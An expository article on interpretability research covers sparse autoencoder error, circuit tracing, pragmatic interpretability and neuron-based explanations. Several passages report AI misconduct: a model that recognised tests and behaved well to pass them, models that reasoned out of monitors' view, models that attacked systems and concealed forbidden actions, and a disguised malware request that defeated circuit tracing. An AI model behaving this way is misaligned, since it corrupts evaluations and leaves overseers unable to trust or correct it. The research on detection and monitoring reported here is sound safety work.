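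The correct dictionary can even have a larger error than an incorrect one. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026; first released in August 2025) explains how this happens when an SAE may use too few latents at a time. Suppose two features usually occur together, each at strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per token. When both occur, an SAE with the correct dictionary can reconstruct only one of them, leaving a squared error of 1. A latent that points halfway between the two features reconstructs both exactly, although it matches neither.

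Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with 50 artificial features, of which 11 were active on average. They trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. The trained SAE, whose latents were mixtures of features, had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88. In a smaller experiment, they started an SAE at the correct solution with an L0 slightly too low, and training moved it away from that solution. They also proved that, under the assumptions of their model, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low.

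Setting L0 too high also mixes features, but many latents remain correct. Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error was roughly constant at a fixed L0 but fell when the SAEs could use more latents per activation. Some of what looks like a permanent limit may therefore come from forcing the SAE to describe each activation with too few latents.

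### Looking for rare features in one subject

Since added latents mostly go to common features, another option is to change the training data so that the rare features of interest become common. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, did this for one subject at a time. They took a small sample of text on the subject, searched a large general collection for similar text, and continued training an existing SAE on the results. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of related text.

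They also tried a different training objective. Ordinary training minimizes the average error. Their "tilted" objective gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on example $i$. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, but the tilted value approaches 5 as $t$ grows, so training focuses on the worst example. In a very small model, this reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error.

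The physics SAE reconstructed physics text better than an SAE given further training on general text, and its latents promoted a larger share of the rare words in physics papers. That share is only a rough measure of how well the SAE captures rare concepts, because rare words don't always correspond to rare concepts.

The team also tested whether the method could help remove a bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for detecting gender and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialized one. Retraining the classifier raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, which removed almost all of the specialized SAE's advantage.

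Gender is not a rare concept in biographies, but a further experiment comes closer to the problem of missing features. The researchers cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its size, which removed many of the latents it needed. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 48.6%, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1%. After specialized training, the smaller dictionary reached 78.8%, or 88.5% when the classifier was also retrained.

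Specialized training can recover useful features without a dictionary of a billion latents, but someone has to choose the subject first, as with a probe.

### Error nodes in circuit diagrams

Gaps in a dictionary become harder to ignore when researchers try to trace a whole computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes how Anthropic diagrams the steps between a prompt and the model's next token. The main tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the residual stream and predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks, so its latents can stand in for the model's neurons. Each latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

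The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, had 30 million latents. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token. A transcoder with 10 million latents for a smaller research model had an error of 11.5%. When this transcoder replaced the smaller model's MLP blocks, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded those that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. Small errors in each layer add up from layer to layer.

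To explain what the original model did on a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing amount back at each layer and token. These corrections, called error nodes, make the numbers in the diagram add up exactly to the model's real output. An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, so the diagram shows what it affects but not where it came from or what it represents. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output started at the prompt's tokens and 39% at error nodes.

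Ameisen and colleagues use "dark matter" for the mechanisms their method leaves unobserved, and attribute it partly to dictionaries too small to hold every concept the model may represent. This connects the term's two meanings, since error nodes measure reconstruction error and missing features are one cause of that error.

Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. In one test, Claude refused a malware request disguised with scrambled letters and odd capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the text was so unlike the transcoder's training data. It is a weakness in a safety tool, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text.

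Diagrams with few error nodes can still leave out important steps. The method takes as given which words the model's attention heads attend to, without explaining why, and this gap doesn't appear as an error node. For example, if a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the diagram shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not why the attention heads attended to that word.

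In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the diagrams gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Those partial explanations can still pass a direct test. Claude answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California, Claude answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the Texas features helped produce the original answer.

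A diagram is much harder to interpret when an expected step is missing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude sometimes chooses a rhyming word before starting the line that will end with that word. They found features for the planned word in about half of the poems examined. In the other half, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words Claude planned to use.

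## March 2025 to December 2026: whether a full account is needed, and whether superposition is real

A dictionary with gaps may still be good enough for practical jobs, such as spotting harmful requests. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this and reported disappointing results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues). By the end of 2026, both DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped treating a complete account of a model as their main goal. Other researchers kept that goal but tried to reach it without dictionaries, by training simpler networks or reading the neurons directly.

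### Practical tests of incomplete dictionaries

DeepMind's task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). The team kept some jailbreaks out of the training data to test whether a detector would still work on new ones.

The team compared dense probes, which can use every number in the activation, with sparse probes, which can use only a few SAE latents. The dense probes performed nearly perfectly, and the sparse probes did worse. The team had expected the sparse probes to cope better with new jailbreaks, because a dense probe has thousands of adjustable weights and might pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts, whereas a few meaningful latents leave less room for that. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

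The comparison doesn't show that missing features caused the failure. Smith and colleagues also knew of problems with the latents a dictionary contains. Many stay inactive on texts where their concept is plainly present, and weak activations often don't seem to mean anything. In "feature absorption", a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, so a latent for animals might not activate on the word "dog". A sparse probe built on such latents would miss harmful prompts even if the dictionary's reconstruction error were small.

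Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found simple methods hard to beat. SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but the team then got similar results without them. The team did not rule out other uses for SAEs. Such tests also favour probes, since a dictionary's appeal was that it might find things nobody had thought to label.

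### Giving up the complete account

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. Engels had earlier led the work that split SAE error into linear and nonlinear parts.

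The team later thought they had progressed much more slowly in 2024 than they could have, because they judged SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and they had no way to interpret smaller improvements, asking "what does lower but still non-zero error mean?" They now recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would convince a sceptical researcher of progress towards the real goal.

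Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The true rate could be higher, since the subtraction only partly removed the awareness. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple change had worked better than more complex methods.

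The example is a good one, but the researchers had noticed an implausible score and guessed the reason before they looked for a matching direction. This approach helps little with problems that leave no such clue.

Some critics worry more about what the field will stop learning. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by asking how they will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later online critique, argues that if interpretability has to beat easier methods that use only a model's behaviour, the work that survives will be whatever beats them, whether or not it explains anything. DeepMind's own results partly support this, since dense probes performed best without explaining how the model represents harmful intent.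 Nanda and colleagues say they don't want ambitious work to stop, but they dispute how much of the field's effort it deserves.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had kept the long-term aim of decomposing models into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

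The main reason is that reading what a model writes may no longer be enough. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. After such incidents, investigators need to know what led the model to act, which Lindsey regards as a natural question for interpretability.

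The tools that Anthropic now favours translate activations into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model under study. The first learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the second learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This is the same basic idea as an SAE, with a passage of text in place of a list of latents.

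The method helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, revealing cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers had to confirm their case studies by independent methods because the training does not directly reward true descriptions. If the first copy consistently used a wrong word and the second learned to decode it, the reconstruction would be excellent, but the description would mislead a human reader. Korznikov and colleagues had found the same weakness in SAEs, though text is easier to believe than latents because it is easier to read.

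Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools in production. They can catch some problems that a model's written output doesn't reveal, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. When a monitor flags nothing, or a search of an incomplete dictionary finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Training networks that are easier to take apart

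Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's study of how SAE error changes with dictionary size, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Gao argued that knowing a model's mechanisms helps most when several explanations fit its behaviour, for instance when a model might be behaving well only because it is scheming. Gao had already proposed a stricter standard for explanations in a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, which suggested judging SAEs partly by whether researchers could state necessary and sufficient conditions for a latent to be active.

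Gao and other OpenAI researchers had just tried a different way to meet that standard, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). Bricken and colleagues had tried limiting the number of active neurons, without success. The OpenAI team instead trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Then, for each of several simple tasks, they removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need. What remained was often small enough for a person to follow.

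At a given size, sparser weights make a model easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Commercial models have many thousands of times more. The team had some preliminary success in using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. This result would matter most for dark matter, because the models people want to check already exist.

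### The claim that neurons are already readable

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks that ordinary networks never needed untangling. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

Part of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature this way so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

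InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed full of arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. When Cammarata made the network smaller, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. Under superposition, one would expect them to mix more unrelated things. Older designs may behave differently. For AlexNet, another early image network, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found neurons a poorer basis for explanation than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

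For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. In many current models, a neuron computes two numbers from the activation $x$ and multiplies them:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\mathrm{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\mathrm{up}}\cdot x)$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes very negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If SiLU's input is 2, a second factor of 3 gives an output of about 5.3, and a second factor of −3 gives about −5.3. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this output and adds the result to the residual stream, so the output's two signs, called poles, have opposite effects and can have different meanings.

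In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues scored neurons in their one-layer model for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends largely on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts the later uses as offshoots of the first. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Watching the neuron develop during training gives good evidence that its uses are connected, but without that history, an imaginative interpreter could link almost any two uses.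 Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and admits that it changes with the threshold for weak activations.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid some of this difficulty by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, they found a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 that is active on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An existing automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, didn't mention the name.

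In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This counts against arbitrary packing, because a neuron always adds the same vector, at varying strength and with either sign. If that vector mixed two unrelated concepts, both should show up whenever the neuron is strongly active. However, they read the vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and any part of a vector that it cannot read could still hold something else.

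Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet decomposed the residual stream, so their gaps could be real even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

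Readable neurons would still change Olah's estimate. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, far fewer than the facts it can recall, so it cannot have a separate neuron for each coffee shop. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. On this view, a rare fact is a combination of more common pieces. Smith had suggested something similar when criticizing the strong feature hypothesis.

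### What a neuron-based account leaves out

Neurons have no reconstruction error, because the outputs of all the neurons in an MLP block, each multiplied by its fixed vector, add up to the block's exact output. Dark matter in the later sense therefore disappears, but only as long as the account includes every neuron. Once researchers drop weak activations and replace the rest with short descriptions, they again have an unexplained remainder to measure.

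Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When the team kept the 320 with the strongest outputs on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, loss rose by 2.9%.

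The equivalent reduction in training compute depends on how loss falls as compute grows. Suppose the original loss is 2, so the new loss is 2.058. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model trained with 56% of the compute would do as well. But if 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable, and only the remaining 0.3 shrinks, with compute to the power −0.15, a model would need only 31% of the compute. Both curves are roughly realistic for language models. The 2.9% increase in loss is therefore equivalent to a 44% or 69% reduction in compute, which is large but smaller than the 90% reduction for OpenAI's SAE at a single layer of GPT-4.

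The comparison slightly favors the neurons, because Tigges and colleagues left the attention heads and the "shared expert", an extra block that processes every token, unchanged. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an anonymous group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule once the shared expert is included. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit.

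The group then applied that limit to 23 open models. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
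| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers don't contradict Cammarata's main claim, since each of the 286,000 neurons could be perfectly readable, but they do mean that a complete explanation of even one token would be very long. Explaining a single answer may take far fewer neurons, because most of what a model computes on a token is irrelevant to that answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for tracing circuits.

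Inneratom-ai also questioned whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. In two such models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the router sorting tokens before they reached the neurons. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it receives.

The descriptions of the neurons are less complete than the neurons themselves. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The predictions were correct 95% of the time, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. If a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the errors are spread evenly, a 5% error rate gives about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

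A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. The other 27% measures what a description misses more directly than the 2.9% rise in loss does, because the surviving neurons kept their exact values in the loss experiment. But the test covers only one neuron at a time, and errors in thousands of descriptions might add up across layers, as they did with Anthropic's transcoders.

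The descriptions work worst on weak activations. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include voyages in general and the steam engines of the period. The small rise in loss suggests that most weak activations matter little on ordinary text, but they might matter more on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The concern is reasonable, because Anthropic's circuit diagrams had failed on a request disguised with scrambled letters.

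If nobody yet understands 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles remain unexplained. Researchers can list these poles and measure what each one does, which is a much better position than having an unknown number of missing features. But even a full list of readable neurons would not show why the model's attention heads move information from one word to another. Nor would it show every way the model can combine neurons, and a plan to deceive might consist entirely of neurons with innocent descriptions.

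Neurons have so far done respectably in practical tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. These neurons usually beat keyword search but lost to trained classifiers, much as SAEs had lost to probes at DeepMind. Neurons were more useful for finding things nobody had labelled. They helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models, and they helped show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods appear to hide dangerous knowledge rather than remove it.
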